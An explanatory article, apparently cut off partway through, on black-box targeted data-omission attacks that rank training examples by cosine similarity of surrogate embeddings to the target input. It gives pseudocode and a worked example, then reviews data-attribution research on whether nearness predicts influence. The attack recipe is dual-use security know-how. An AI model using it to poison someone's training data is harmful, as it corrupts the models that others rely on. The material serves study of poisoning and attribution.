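# Black-box nearest-neighbour attacks on training data using cosine similarity of surrogate embeddings

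## Background: attacks on training data, embeddings and nearest neighbours

A black-box nearest-neighbour attack on training data makes a machine-learning classifier mislabel one chosen input. The attacker does not alter that input or know which model the classifier will use, but can tamper with some of the training examples. To choose those examples, the attacker uses a different model to turn each example and the chosen input into vectors of numbers, then picks the examples whose vectors are closest in direction to the input's. *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* (Barash, Farchi and colleagues, 2021) combines these elements in an attack that only removes examples. The elements come from earlier research on machine-learning security and image recognition, and from a classification method of the early 1950s.

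### Classifiers and retraining

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "frog" or "ship" for a photograph. Engineers usually build one by assembling a training set of labelled inputs and running a training algorithm that adjusts the classifier until its labels largely agree with those in the set. They then measure its accuracy on test inputs not used in training. Many experiments on this subject use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

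A learning algorithm often has to return a new model when its training data change. For this reason, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, define the risk from an attack for the learning algorithm rather than for a finished model.

How the new model differs depends on which parts of it the training can adjust. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, took an image network that others had trained, froze all but its last layer, and retrained that layer to tell dogs from fish. Their training set held 900 photographs of each, plus one that they had doctored. On average, that one photograph turned the decision boundary (the surface between inputs that get one label and inputs that get the other) by 23 degrees. In all 1,099 trials the retrained classifier mislabelled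 the test photograph they had chosen, while overall accuracy fell by only about 0.2% from 99.5%. The setting favoured the attack, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit them all. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers of another network, the boundary barely moved. Instead, the earlier layers changed in a way that put the doctored image back among images of its own class. The attack's best success rate was then 60%, which took about 50 doctored images.

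### Targeted poisoning

Data poisoning means changing a training set in order to change the model trained on it, which is called the victim. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the victim to give a single input, the target input, a different label from the one it would receive without the attack. The original label is the source label, and the one the attacker wants is the wanted label. In Gao and colleagues' formal version, the attacker knows the target input and may change at most m training examples, where m is the budget.

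They count any wrong label as a success for the attacker. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts only the label the attacker wanted, which is harder to achieve because, with ten classes, only one of the nine wrong labels qualifies. A success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition the researchers used.

An attacker may be able to influence a model only through its training data. Shafahi and colleagues describe a retailer who wants an organisation's spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer can add to the filter's training data by emailing people in the organisation, but cannot edit the competitor's emails. This rules out the better-known attack, the adversarial example, in which the attacker alters the input to an already trained model, usually slightly. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018),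 in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, mention a slightly defaced stop sign that a self-driving car classifies as a yield sign.

Test-time attacks like these also exist against nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input according to the closest training examples. They are easily confused with nearest-neighbour attacks on training data because the names are similar. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) shifted images of handwritten digits towards training examples with other labels, so that the classifier would find different neighbours. Without changing any pixel by more than a fifth of its range, they cut the accuracy of one such classifier, which looks for neighbours in the layers of a neural network, from 98.83% to 17.44%. Wang and colleagues proved that a classifier's vulnerability depends on how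 many neighbours it consults. If that number stays fixed as the training set grows, ever smaller changes to the input are enough wherever the classes overlap. Both works study attackers who change the input, whereas an attacker who poisons the data leaves the input unchanged and removes or changes the training examples around it.

A backdoor also starts with tampered training data. The attacker plants a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of some training images, so that the victim model later mislabels any image with the patch. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a vision system that fails to identify any person wearing a shirt with a certain symbol on it. The attacker therefore has to alter both the training data and, later, each input that should set off the backdoor. According to *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues,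 2026), a backdoor gives the attacker control of "a whole region of input space", whereas a targeted attack gives control of only a single point. The trigger is a more reliable way to distinguish the two than the number of inputs, which Schwarzschild and colleagues do not think is essential, since one could design a triggerless attack against a handful of inputs.

The earliest poisoning attacks were cruder and aimed to make the model bad at everything. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls these availability attacks in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In a 2008 example, researchers trained a spam filter on spam containing many words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to flag legitimate mail as well. An operator will usually notice such an attack because the standard accuracy figures fall sharply, whereas a targeted attack barely changes them.

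### Ways of changing a training set

Someone with access to a training set can remove examples, relabel them, add new ones or alter the inputs. Gao and colleagues define one class of attacker that removes examples, one that relabels them and one that adds them, as well as a stronger class that can replace any m examples with anything. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) likewise treats arbitrary replacement as the general case and relabelling as a special case.

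Removal fits this scheme less neatly, because replacement keeps the training set at its original size. NIST's definition of data poisoning covers only the insertion and modification of examples, but *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) explicitly lists removal. Gao and colleagues class removal among the weaker attacks. That seems right in terms of raw power, because in an omission attack, where the attacker only removes examples, the victim still learns only from genuine data.

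Shafahi and colleagues introduced the term "clean-label" for attacks in which each manipulated example still carries the label that an expert would give it. The condition matters because attackers often cannot control the labels. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where an attacker can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus software labels them. Published attacks presented as clean-label do not always meet the condition. When Schwarzschild and colleagues re-created several of them, one had distorted an image of a cat beyond recognition. An omission attack is almost automatically clean-label, since it leaves the remaining examples as they were collected. Relabelling is not clean-label, because it consists entirely of assigning false labels.

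### What the attacker knows

Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the victim. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the architecture (the arrangement of the model's parts) and the training settings. NIST defines a black-box attacker as one who knows almost nothing and can at most query the trained model and read its answers. Grey-box attackers fall in between and may, for instance, know the architecture but not the trained parameters. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) uses a similar scale and explicitly rules out direct access to the training data for the black-box attacker.

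By these definitions, the attacker in a nearest-neighbour attack is grey-box. This attacker has the training data, the target input, the ability to change up to m examples, and another model, the surrogate, to use in place of the victim. The attacker does not know the victim's architecture or settings, and the method does not call for queries to the victim. Barash and colleagues nevertheless call this black-box, a term they use whenever the attacker lacks the victim's exact configuration, even if the attacker knows its general type. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing the risks of attacks on machine learning, uses the term similarly. It lists a "Black-Box Transferable Targeted Data Poisoning Attack (Using Training Data)" separately from the same attack with surrogate data. In this usage, "black-box" refers to the attacker's ignorance of the model, and the attacker may still have full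 knowledge of the data.

Most poisoning methods are less effective when the attacker doesn't know the victim's model. Schwarzschild and colleagues crafted poisoned images using one network, then tested them on victim models that used either the same network or a different one. Bullseye Polytope, the most successful method when the network was known, produced the attacker's intended label in 85% of trials on CIFAR-10, but in only 8.5% when the victim used a different network.

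### Embeddings and cosine similarity

The surrogate supplies the embeddings. An embedding is the vector of numbers that a model computes for an input, usually taken from the layer just before its final output. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes GoogLeNet, the image network that Barash and colleagues used as their surrogate for CIFAR-10. GoogLeNet receives a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers. Its layers reduce the image to a grid of 7 by 7 positions, with 1,024 numbers at each position. The network then averages over the 49 positions, which leaves a single list of 1,024 numbers. A final linear layer uses this list to compute 1,000 scores, one for each class that the network can recognise.

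The list of 1,024 numbers is the embedding. An attacker who needs only the embedding can ignore the thousand scores, so the surrogate's classes can differ from the victim's. The layer before the output is a natural place to take the embedding from because, according to Shafahi and colleagues, it "encodes high-level semantic features". Roughly, this means that two photographs of frogs may have similar embeddings even if their pixels have little in common.

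Other networks produce lists of different lengths, such as 512 numbers for the ResNet-18 that Han and colleagues build on and 2,048 for the InceptionV3 in the dog-and-fish experiment. Each network also learns its own features, so the tenth number in one list need not mean the same as the tenth in another. The attacker therefore has to run the target input and the training examples through the same surrogate before comparing them.

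For two embeddings u and v, the cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. To get the dot product, multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and each has length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Cosine distance is one minus the similarity, here 0.04, and the nearest neighbour of an input is the example at the smallest distance from it.

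### Two uses of nearest neighbours

The K-nearest-neighbour classifier finds the K training examples closest to an input, by Euclidean distance, cosine distance or some other measure, and returns the most common label among them. With K = 5, an input whose nearest neighbours are three frogs and two ships is labelled a frog. If two labels tie, the classifier needs another rule, such as a fixed ranking of the labels. Jia and colleagues note that, with good embeddings, this old method can be about as accurate as a neural network.

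A nearest-neighbour classifier needs almost no training in the usual sense, since it stores the examples themselves. Sitawarin and Wagner remark that its training set is in some sense equivalent to the weights of other models. Deleting an example changes the classifier without retraining.

Barash and colleagues describe their attack as "inspired by" the K-nearest-neighbour classifier. It borrows the classifier's search for the closest examples, but not its vote. The attacker uses the search to decide which m examples to remove, while the victim model may be a deep network or a decision tree, neither of which looks up neighbours. K and m are separate quantities. K is the number of neighbours that vote when the victim is a nearest-neighbour classifier, and m limits how many examples the attacker can remove. For example, an attacker with a budget of 20 removals may face a victim that uses five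 neighbours.

The two uses of nearest neighbours coincide only when the victim is a K-nearest-neighbour classifier that measures distance the same way as the attacker. The examples nearest to the target input then vote on its label, so they influence it by definition. With any other victim, the attacker assumes that the examples closest to the target input in the surrogate's embedding are also the ones that determine its label.

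## How the attack chooses and removes training examples

*Learner-Independent Targeted Data Omission Attacks*, presented at a workshop in New York in February 2020, introduced the first omission attack. The attack was motivated by the observation that most poisoning attacks work against one learning algorithm and fail against others. According to the paper, an attack that only removes examples would be simpler to carry out and analyse, and would succeed whichever algorithm the victim uses.

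The 2020 method was "learner-independent" only in the sense that it worked on many kinds of model; the attacker still had to know which model they were attacking. According to Barash and colleagues, the 2020 work covered only white-box attacks on two-class tasks. Their own 2021 paper added tasks with more classes and attackers who do not know the victim's configuration. The nearest-neighbour method is meant for these attackers.

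### The steps

In pseudocode, the attack is:

```
given:  training set D, with n labelled examples (x, y)
        target input t, wanted label w
        surrogate g, which turns an input into an embedding
        budget m, at most the square root of n

compute g(t)
for each (x, y) in D with y different from w:
    score(x) = cosine similarity of g(x) and g(t)
sort the scored examples, highest score first
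R = the first m of them
hand over D without R; the victim trains on it
```

Barash and colleagues use a surrogate for this method only when the victim is a deep network. Against other victims, such as decision trees, they measure distance directly on the data. The attacker therefore has to know, or guess, whether the victim is a deep network.

How much an attacker loses by skipping the embedding probably depends on the data. In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) found the nearest training example to each of 1,000 test inputs by cosine distance, using vectors from several layers of a network. They checked how often that example's label matched the network's prediction. On CIFAR-10 it matched for 32.8% of inputs at the first layer, which is still close to the raw pixels, and for 87.7% at the layer before the output. On MNIST, which contains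 handwritten digits, it already matched for 96.2% at the first layer. Distances on nearly raw data are therefore a fair guide to a network's predictions for simple images like these digits, but a poor one for photographs.

The condition on y in the loop excludes examples with the attacker's desired label from the ranking. These examples stay in the training set because they support that label.

The cap on m allows 100 removals from a training set of 10,000 (1%) and 1,000 from a set of a million (0.1%), so the maximum share shrinks as the set grows. Removals can still be a noticeable share of one class. In a set of 50,000 with ten equal classes, the cap is 223 examples, or 0.45% of the data. If all of them came from the target input's own class, that class would lose about 4.5% of its examples.

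The attack takes little computation. The attacker passes each training example through the surrogate once, computes its similarity to the target input and sorts the results. With 50,000 examples and embeddings of 1,024 numbers, the dot products take about 51 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do quickly, so most of the time is spent computing the embeddings. The attacker can store these and reuse them for other target inputs. If the surrogate is a pretrained network, the attacker doesn't need to train anything.

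The method also has no built-in way to check whether the removals are likely to work. To find out, an attacker has to train a model on the reduced data and look at its answer, and the victim's model may still behave differently.

### A worked example

Suppose the surrogate's embeddings have only two numbers and the target input's embedding is (1, 0). The training set holds four cats and two dogs. The victim labels the target input a cat, and the attacker wants it labelled a dog.

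| Example | Label | Embedding | Cosine similarity to (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | cat | (2, 0.2) | 0.995 |
| b | cat | (1, 0.3) | 0.958 |
| e | dog | (1, 0.5) | 0.894 |
| c | cat | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.857 |
| d | cat | (1, 1) | 0.707 |
| f | dog | (0.3, 1) | 0.287 |

The dot product of a with (1, 0) is 2 and the length of a is √4.04, or about 2.01, so the similarity is 0.995. The attacker leaves out the dogs e and f and ranks the rest in the order a, b, c, d. The square root of six is about 2.45, so the largest budget allowed is m = 2, and the attacker removes a and b. The nearest remaining example is now e, a dog, just ahead of the cat c. A victim that copies the label of the single nearest example changes its answer from cat to dog.

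Against that victim, the method finds the smallest set of examples whose removal makes the attack succeed. The attacker has to remove every non-dog example that is closer than the nearest dog. There are two of these, and removing both is enough.

For the same reason, the attacker ranks every example that lacks the wanted label, not only the cats. If the data also held a rabbit with similarity 0.9, just ahead of e, the attacker would have to remove it too. Otherwise the victim would predict "rabbit", which is wrong but not what the attacker wanted. This applies to a nearest-neighbour victim. Against a neural network, an attacker may do better to rank only examples with the source label.

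Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, use the same order of removal for a more benign purpose. They feed a language model's embeddings to a simple classifier, such as a nearest-neighbour vote, which makes the decision. A person contesting the decision can then ask which training examples would have to be removed to change it. For the neighbour vote, Su and colleagues filter the examples by label and delete the nearest first. This classifier needs no retraining, so they can immediately check whether a deletion has changed the predicted label, which an attacker facing an unknown network cannot do.

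Removing the nearest examples has a less certain effect when the victim is a neural network. Yadav and Chaudhuri tested a procedure very similar to the attack, though to study explanations rather than security. For each of 500 test inputs, they removed the 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 nearest training examples by cosine distance in the network's last layer, regardless of label. They then retrained the network from scratch and recorded whether the predicted label had changed. On MNIST, it changed for at most 1% of the inputs. On CIFAR-10, it changed for 21.2% when one example was removed and 19.5% when twenty were, with no upward trend in between.

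One missing photograph out of 50,000 is unlikely to explain why a fifth of the labels changed. Training a network involves chance, and two runs on the same data can disagree about difficult inputs. Yadav and Chaudhuri do not report how many labels changed when they retrained with nothing removed, but their other measurements also suggest that chance played a large part. On CIFAR-10 the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction is, fell on average after the removals and rose for only about 30% of the inputs. Since they counted any change of label, some of the changes may have been corrections. The flat trend is therefore more informative than the 21%. If the predictions had depended on the nearest examples, removing twenty of them should have changed more labels than removing one.

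### Greedy and genetic search

Barash and colleagues compare the nearest-neighbour method with two searches that measure the effect of removals by retraining. The ideal search would try every set of m examples, train a model without each set and keep a set whose removal produced the wanted label. This is infeasible even for small problems, since there are about 17 trillion ways to remove 10 examples from 100. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) also call brute force intractable in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, where they look for the smallest set whose removal would flip a given prediction.

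A greedy search chooses which examples to remove one at a time. In each round, it retrains the model without each remaining example in turn and keeps the removal that brings the prediction closest to the wanted label. Leaving out each example once takes as many retrainings as there are examples, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes this test as computationally prohibitive for large datasets. A greedy search needs about that many retrainings for every example it removes. For 50,000 examples and a budget of 223 removals, a full search would mean training about 10 million models.

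A greedy search also needs a graded measure, such as the model's confidence in each label. In the cat and dog example, removing any one training example leaves the answer at "cat", so labels alone give no basis for removing example a first.

In a genetic search, the attacker keeps a collection of candidate sets of examples to remove. For each set, the attacker trains a model without those examples. The attacker then discards the sets that worked worst and makes new ones by combining and slightly changing the others. The sets should improve over repeated rounds. Testing 50 sets in each of 40 rounds would take 2,000 trainings, which is far fewer than a full greedy search needs, but the nearest-neighbour method needs none.

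In return, the genetic search tests the whole set at once. Scoring examples separately and taking the top of the list takes little computation, and the same scores work for any budget. But as *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes, this method leaves out interactions between examples and can count near-duplicates more than once. Interactions matter in the small example too, where removing a or b alone changes nothing but removing both changes the label. The cosine ranking happens to handle this case well, because a and b are both close to the target input and so end up next to each other on the list. It would do worse if the training set held many near-copies of one cat and the victim depended more on other examples, because the copies would use up the budget.

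Other methods estimate the effect of a removal without retraining for each candidate. Yang and colleagues use influence functions, formulas that approximate how a trained model would change if certain examples had been absent. For simple text classifiers, they often found fairly small sets whose removal did flip the prediction. For deep networks, Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) is far more accurate than earlier methods and predicts the effect of random deletions almost perfectly. It differentiates the prediction through the entire training run, calculating how a small change in the weight of each training example would have carried through every step. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, try to reduce its largest computational demand, a separate run for every prediction.

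That much computation would hardly be an obstacle for an attacker with a single target input, who needs only one prediction. The difficulty is that the attacker would need to know the victim's training run in detail, because *MAGIC* is designed to predict how one particular model would respond to changes in its data, not how a learning algorithm behaves in general. An attacker would also remove carefully chosen examples, and accuracy on random deletions does not guarantee accuracy on those.

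In most of the white-box tests by Barash and colleagues, where the attacker knows the victim's model, the genetic search had an attack success rate between 0.80 and 1.00. It did much worse when the attacker ran the search on one kind of model and the victim used another. On a two-class version of MNIST, with a neural network as the victim, its success rate fell to 0.27, while the nearest-neighbour method, which takes less computation, reached 0.45. With only two classes, any wrong label is also the one the attacker wants, so both definitions of success give the same figures.

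### Why a tuned search may transfer badly

The small example shows how a search can go wrong. Suppose the attacker does not know that the victim copies the label of the nearest example. The attacker instead uses a stand-in classifier that averages the embeddings of each class and picks the class whose average has the highest cosine similarity to the target input's embedding. That embedding is (1, 0), and its similarity is 0.93 to the cats' average and 0.65 to the dogs' average, so this classifier also predicts cat.

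Suppose a search can remove any two of the six examples. Only removing a and f makes the class-average classifier predict dog. Removing f, the dog that points furthest away from the target input, raises the dogs' similarity to 0.89, and removing a lowers the cats' to 0.84. This pair works on the search's own model but fails against the actual victim, because the cat b, at 0.958, is now the nearest example and removing f has no effect on that.

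Like a search, the nearest-neighbour method can fail. If the victim were the class-average classifier, the method would remove a and b, and the victim would still output cat, by 0.76 to 0.65. But the method's choice does not depend on a detail of one model's decision rule, whereas the removal of f did.

A search over thousands of candidate sets has many more chances to find such a detail. It may also select a set by chance. If one training run happens to produce a model that is unsure about the target input, the search may select the set that was missing from that run, even though the effect may disappear when the model is retrained. The nearest-neighbour method proposes one set without comparing it with others, which avoids this kind of accidental selection but leaves no way to replace a bad set.

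In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) study the problem more generally, with attackers who optimise a manipulated example on a surrogate and then use it against another model. When the surrogate is complex, the attacker's objective has many local maxima, and the attacker may settle on one that other models do not share. In their illustration, such an attack fails even against the same type of classifier trained on different data. Simpler surrogates give a smoother objective and usually made better stand-ins. Attacks also transferred better when the surrogate and the victim responded to changes in the input in similar ways.

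Their poisoning experiments added examples meant to lower a model's overall accuracy, so the explanation applies to omission attacks only by analogy. An attacker who removes examples chooses between discrete sets and cannot adjust the choice gradually. But a genetic search also favours the sets that score best on its own model, and it can get stuck at a local optimum in the same way.

Demontis and colleagues also point out that, in test-time attacks, an altered input is more likely to fool a second model if the first misclassifies it with high confidence than if it only just crosses the boundary. This may apply to removing training examples too. A search that stops at the first set of removals to flip the surrogate's answer may have only just succeeded, leaving little margin for a different model.

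Poisoning attacks on recommender systems can also fit their surrogate too closely. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used an existing attack to add fake users to a database of film ratings, so that the system would recommend five chosen films more often. The attack optimised the fake users on one recommendation model. When that model was also the victim, a measure of how often the films appeared in users' top ten rose by 32%. For three other models it rose by 16%, 18% and 22%. This drop in effectiveness was smaller than in the omission attack on MNIST. These attackers also had the real training data and lacked only the victim's model.

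Xie and colleagues address this by varying the surrogate during optimisation. At each step, their method looks for a slightly altered version of the surrogate on which the attack works worst, then improves the attack against that version. They report that this makes attacks transfer significantly better. Someone planning an omission attack could use this approach, or could score each candidate set on several different kinds of model, which would take several times as much computation. The first option only tests variants of the same kind of model, so with a neural network as the surrogate, it would not test the attack on a decision tree.

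An attacker who cannot do this has to consider how likely the surrogate is to match the victim. Suppose a genetic search succeeds 80% of the time with the right model and 27% with the wrong one, and the nearest-neighbour method succeeds 45% of the time either way. The search then has a higher expected success rate if the attacker has a better than one-in-three chance of guessing the model correctly. This is a rough estimate, because the 80% is the lower end of results from several tasks and the other two figures come from a single task. It also ignores the computation the search requires, which for a large network could mean thousands of full training runs.

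## Whether the nearest examples are the ones a prediction depends on

The nearest-neighbour attack uses nearness as a sign of influence. It works only if removing the examples closest to the target input changes the prediction more than removing others would, and does so within the attacker's budget. Most of the evidence comes from data attribution, a field that studies which training examples a model's output depends on, usually to explain or debug the model.

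### Removal support and mislabel support

The removal support of an input is the smallest set of training examples whose removal makes newly trained models misclassify that input on average. The mislabel support is the smallest set whose relabelling has the same effect. Both definitions use an average because training involves chance.

There are two ways to take the average. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) average the margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, and count an input as misclassified when the average over the retrained models is below zero. In *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) count an input as misclassified when most of five retrained models get it wrong. The two rules can disagree, because if five models have margins of 1,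 1, 1, −2 and −2, the average is below zero although three of the five are right.

Trying every subset of the training data is infeasible, so researchers rank the examples by some score, remove them from the top of the list, retrain, and look for the smallest number of removals that changes the prediction. This number is an upper bound on how many removals are needed, because a smaller set that isn't at the top of the list might also change the prediction. It can also be used to compare rankings, since a better one needs fewer removals. Researchers have compared embedding distance with other rankings in this way.

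Both kinds of support count any wrong label, so an attacker who wants one particular label may need a larger set.

### How few images a prediction can depend on

Ilyas and colleagues estimated the removal support of 300 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test images. They first trained 300,000 small networks of a type called ResNet-9, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images, and recorded every network's margin on every test image. For each test image they then fitted a linear formula, called a datamodel, which predicts the margin from the list of training images that were present:

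$$\text{predicted margin}(S') = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S'} \theta_i$$

Here S′ is the set of training images used, and the weight θᵢ estimates how much image i adds to the margin. The fitting procedure penalises non-zero weights because most training images are expected to have no effect on a given prediction. On random halves not used in the fitting, the predicted margins correlated at above 0.99 with the average margins of real networks.

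To estimate the support of a test image, Ilyas and colleagues removed the training images with the largest weights, first 10, then 20, 40 and so on up to 1,280. They trained 20 networks at each size and interpolated to find the number of removals at which the average margin reached zero. When they removed exactly that number, the retrained networks misclassified only 67% of the test images. They therefore added 20% to every estimate, which raised the share to 92%.

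About half of the test images had an estimated support of 250 training images or fewer (0.5% of the training set), though the paper's introduction gives the figure as under 200. A fifth had a support of fewer than 40. Giving 35 chosen images the most plausible wrong label was enough to flip half of the predictions. Ilyas and colleagues explain that relabelling takes far fewer images than removal because it adds evidence for a wrong label as well as taking away evidence for the right one.

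A prediction depends mostly on a fairly small share of its training data. Removing as many as 2,560 images with a weight of zero had a negligible effect on the margin. The images with large weights tended to look like the test image. Those with the most positive weights usually came from the same class as the test image, and those with the most negative weights usually came from other classes.

So influential images tend to be similar ones. The attack depends on the converse, that similar images are influential, and the results for that were much weaker. Ilyas and colleagues repeated their search with four other rankings. One used distance in the last layer of a trained ResNet-9, two used gradients (the direction in which training on an example would shift the network's weights), and the last was a random order within the test image's class. Flipping 20% of the predictions took more than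 600 removals with even the best of these rankings, compared with about 40 with datamodels.

### Removing the nearest images and retraining

Singla and colleagues tested a selection method very close to the attack's. They ranked the training images by how close their embeddings were to the test image's, removed the closest and retrained. The embeddings came from a single ResNet-18 that they had trained on CIFAR-10 with MoCo, a self-supervised method, which means it uses no labels. MoCo trains the network to give similar embeddings to two distorted versions of the same photograph and different embeddings to different photographs.

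For each of 100 test images, they used bisection to look for the smallest number of training images whose removal changed the prediction. They began by removing 1,280. If the prediction changed, they tried 640, then 320 or 960 depending on the result, and so on for seven steps. At each step they trained five ResNet-9 networks, or 35 per test image and 3,500 in all. They needed these networks only to measure the effect of the removals, since the ranking used a single self-supervised network.

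Their main comparison was with datamodels and with TRAK, a gradient method from 2023. TRAK approximates a trained network by a linear model whose inputs are the network's gradients, compressed by a random projection. It then averages the resulting scores over several networks. The results for CIFAR-10 are below, together with those from Ilyas and colleagues.

| Ranking | Images removed | Predictions flipped |
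|---|---|---|
| Datamodels, 300,000 networks | fewer than 40 | 20% |
| Datamodels, 300,000 networks | 250 or fewer | about 50% |
| Best of the four simpler rankings | more than 600 | 20% |
| Self-supervised embedding, 1 network | fewer than 500 | 23% |
| Datamodels, 10,000 networks | fewer than 500 | 23% |
| TRAK, 20 networks | fewer than 500 | 16% |
| Self-supervised embedding, 1 network | up to 1,280 | 55% |
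| Datamodels, 10,000 networks | up to 1,280 | 31% |
| TRAK, 20 networks | up to 1,280 | 28% |

The embedding compared even better with the other methods when images were relabelled rather than removed. Relabelling fewer than 30 of the chosen images flipped 47% of the predictions, compared with 50% for datamodels fitted to 300,000 networks and 20% for TRAK with 100 networks. For removal, the largest datamodels still did better, and the embedding's estimate matched theirs for only 14 of the 100 test images.

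These are good results for a method that needs one network. But each class in CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images, so removing 500 takes away a tenth of the class, and removing 1,280 takes away more than a quarter. Losing that many images could weaken the class, whichever images they were. Singla and colleagues do not report the effect of removing the same number at random, so their figures do not separate the effect of nearness from the effect of a smaller class. The comparison with TRAK and datamodels is more informative here, because they removed the same number of images for every ranking.

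Singla and colleagues also tested ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, using a ready-made MoCo network. Of 30 test images, four had their predictions flip after fewer than 16 training images were removed, and 16 after fewer than 130. TRAK gave much looser estimates, although its scores from four networks took up 160 GB, more than ImageNet itself. The evidence is weaker than for CIFAR-10 because they trained only one network at each step. The networks also classified only 67% of ImageNet's test images correctly, and some of the 30 predictions may have flipped by chance.

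Singla and colleagues also ran a test closer to the attacker's situation, using the rankings they had made for ResNet-9 against a different network, MobileNetV2. Datamodels and TRAK, which had relied on scores or gradients from ResNet-9, became much less effective. The embedding ranking now beat TRAK with 100 networks and datamodels fitted to 50,000, though not datamodels fitted to 300,000. The change affected the embedding ranking less because it had never used any information about the victim's architecture.

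### Which choices made the embedding work

Much of this success came from choices that the nearest-neighbour attack does not make. The most important was to rank only training images from the test image's own class. When Singla and colleagues ranked images from all classes together, the removals flipped fewer predictions. The datamodels' negative weights suggest why. If the test image is a cat, a similar photograph of a dog is evidence against "cat", so removing it makes the "cat" prediction less likely to flip. *f-INE* (2025), which presents a method for estimating influence under the randomness of training, reports the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where the training images with low scores typically resembled the test image but came from other classes.

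The attack's ranking leaves out only images with the label the attacker wants, so with ten classes it still includes images with the source label and images with eight other labels. Removing images with those eight labels does little to weaken the model's prediction of the source label.

Self-supervised training also helped. For the same architecture, MoCo embeddings led to smaller support sets than embeddings from a network trained with labels. BYOL and SimCLR also beat the supervised network, but DINO did not. A likely reason is that training with labels teaches a network to ignore differences within a class. Ilyas and colleagues found that ten directions accounted for 95% of the variation in the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Such an embedding separates frogs from ships very well but contains little information about which frogs resemble each other,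 which a ranking within one class requires.

Singla and colleagues also replaced Euclidean distance with a measure based on an exemplar support vector machine. For each test image, they trained a linear classifier to separate that image's embedding from the embeddings of all the training images in its class. They then ranked the training images by their position relative to the classifier's boundary. This gives more weight to the test image's unusual features. For example, if nearly all the frogs in the data are green and sit on leaves, but the test image shows a brown frog on a hand, the measure favours other brown frogs and other hands. With this measure, they found smaller support sets than with Euclidean distance for every embedding they tried. They did not test cosine distance on these embeddings because earlier work had found that it performed about as well as Euclidean distance.

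Gradient cosine similarity compares the gradients of two examples instead of their embeddings. It did worse than the MoCo ranking overall, but better for test images whose predictions flipped after fewer than 200 removals. Most of the attack's permitted range on CIFAR-10 is below 200. Singla and colleagues took the gradients from a ResNet-9, the same architecture as the victim, so the advantage may be smaller for an attacker who uses gradients from an unrelated surrogate.

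Embeddings from two self-supervised networks with a quite different architecture, trained on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10, also worked very well. DreamSim, a similarity measure fitted to people's judgements of which images look alike, agrees with those judgements about 96% of the time, but its ranking was no better a guide to influence than the MoCo ranking.

### Why the two papers disagree

Ilyas and colleagues found distance in embedding space to be a poor guide to support, while Singla and colleagues found it a strong one, but they tested different versions of it. Ilyas and colleagues measured Euclidean distance in a network trained with labels and ranked images of every class. Singla and colleagues changed the distance, the training method and the set of candidates, and each change helped. Ilyas and colleagues also tried cosine distance and averaging the rankings of up to 1,000 networks.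 Neither made much difference, but both tests still used supervised embeddings and ranked images of every class.

The two groups' results are also closer than their conclusions suggest. The best simpler ranking in the 2022 work needed more than 600 removals to flip 20% of predictions. That figure probably includes the extra 20% that Ilyas and colleagues added to their estimates, and would be just above 500 without it. Singla and colleagues, who added no such margin, flipped 23% with fewer than 500. Much of the difference in tone comes from what each group compared the embedding with. Ilyas and colleagues compared it with datamodels fitted to 300,000 networks, while Singla and colleagues emphasise its advantage over versions that take less computation. Full datamodels performed best for removal in both sets of results.

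The attack resembles the weaker version more than the stronger one, because Barash and colleagues used a supervised network, plain cosine similarity and candidates from nearly all classes. But their network, GoogLeNet, distinguishes 1,000 classes, so its embeddings probably preserve more differences among frogs than those of a network trained to recognise only ten.

### Why a close example can have little influence

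The formula behind influence functions helps to explain when nearness and influence coincide. For the loss on the target input and a single missing training example, it is:

$$\Delta L_t \approx \frac{1}{n}\, g_t^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

In this formula, n is the number of training examples, and g_t and g_i are the gradients for the target input and training example i. The matrix H describes how sharply the total loss curves as the weights change. A positive result means removing example i makes the current prediction worse.

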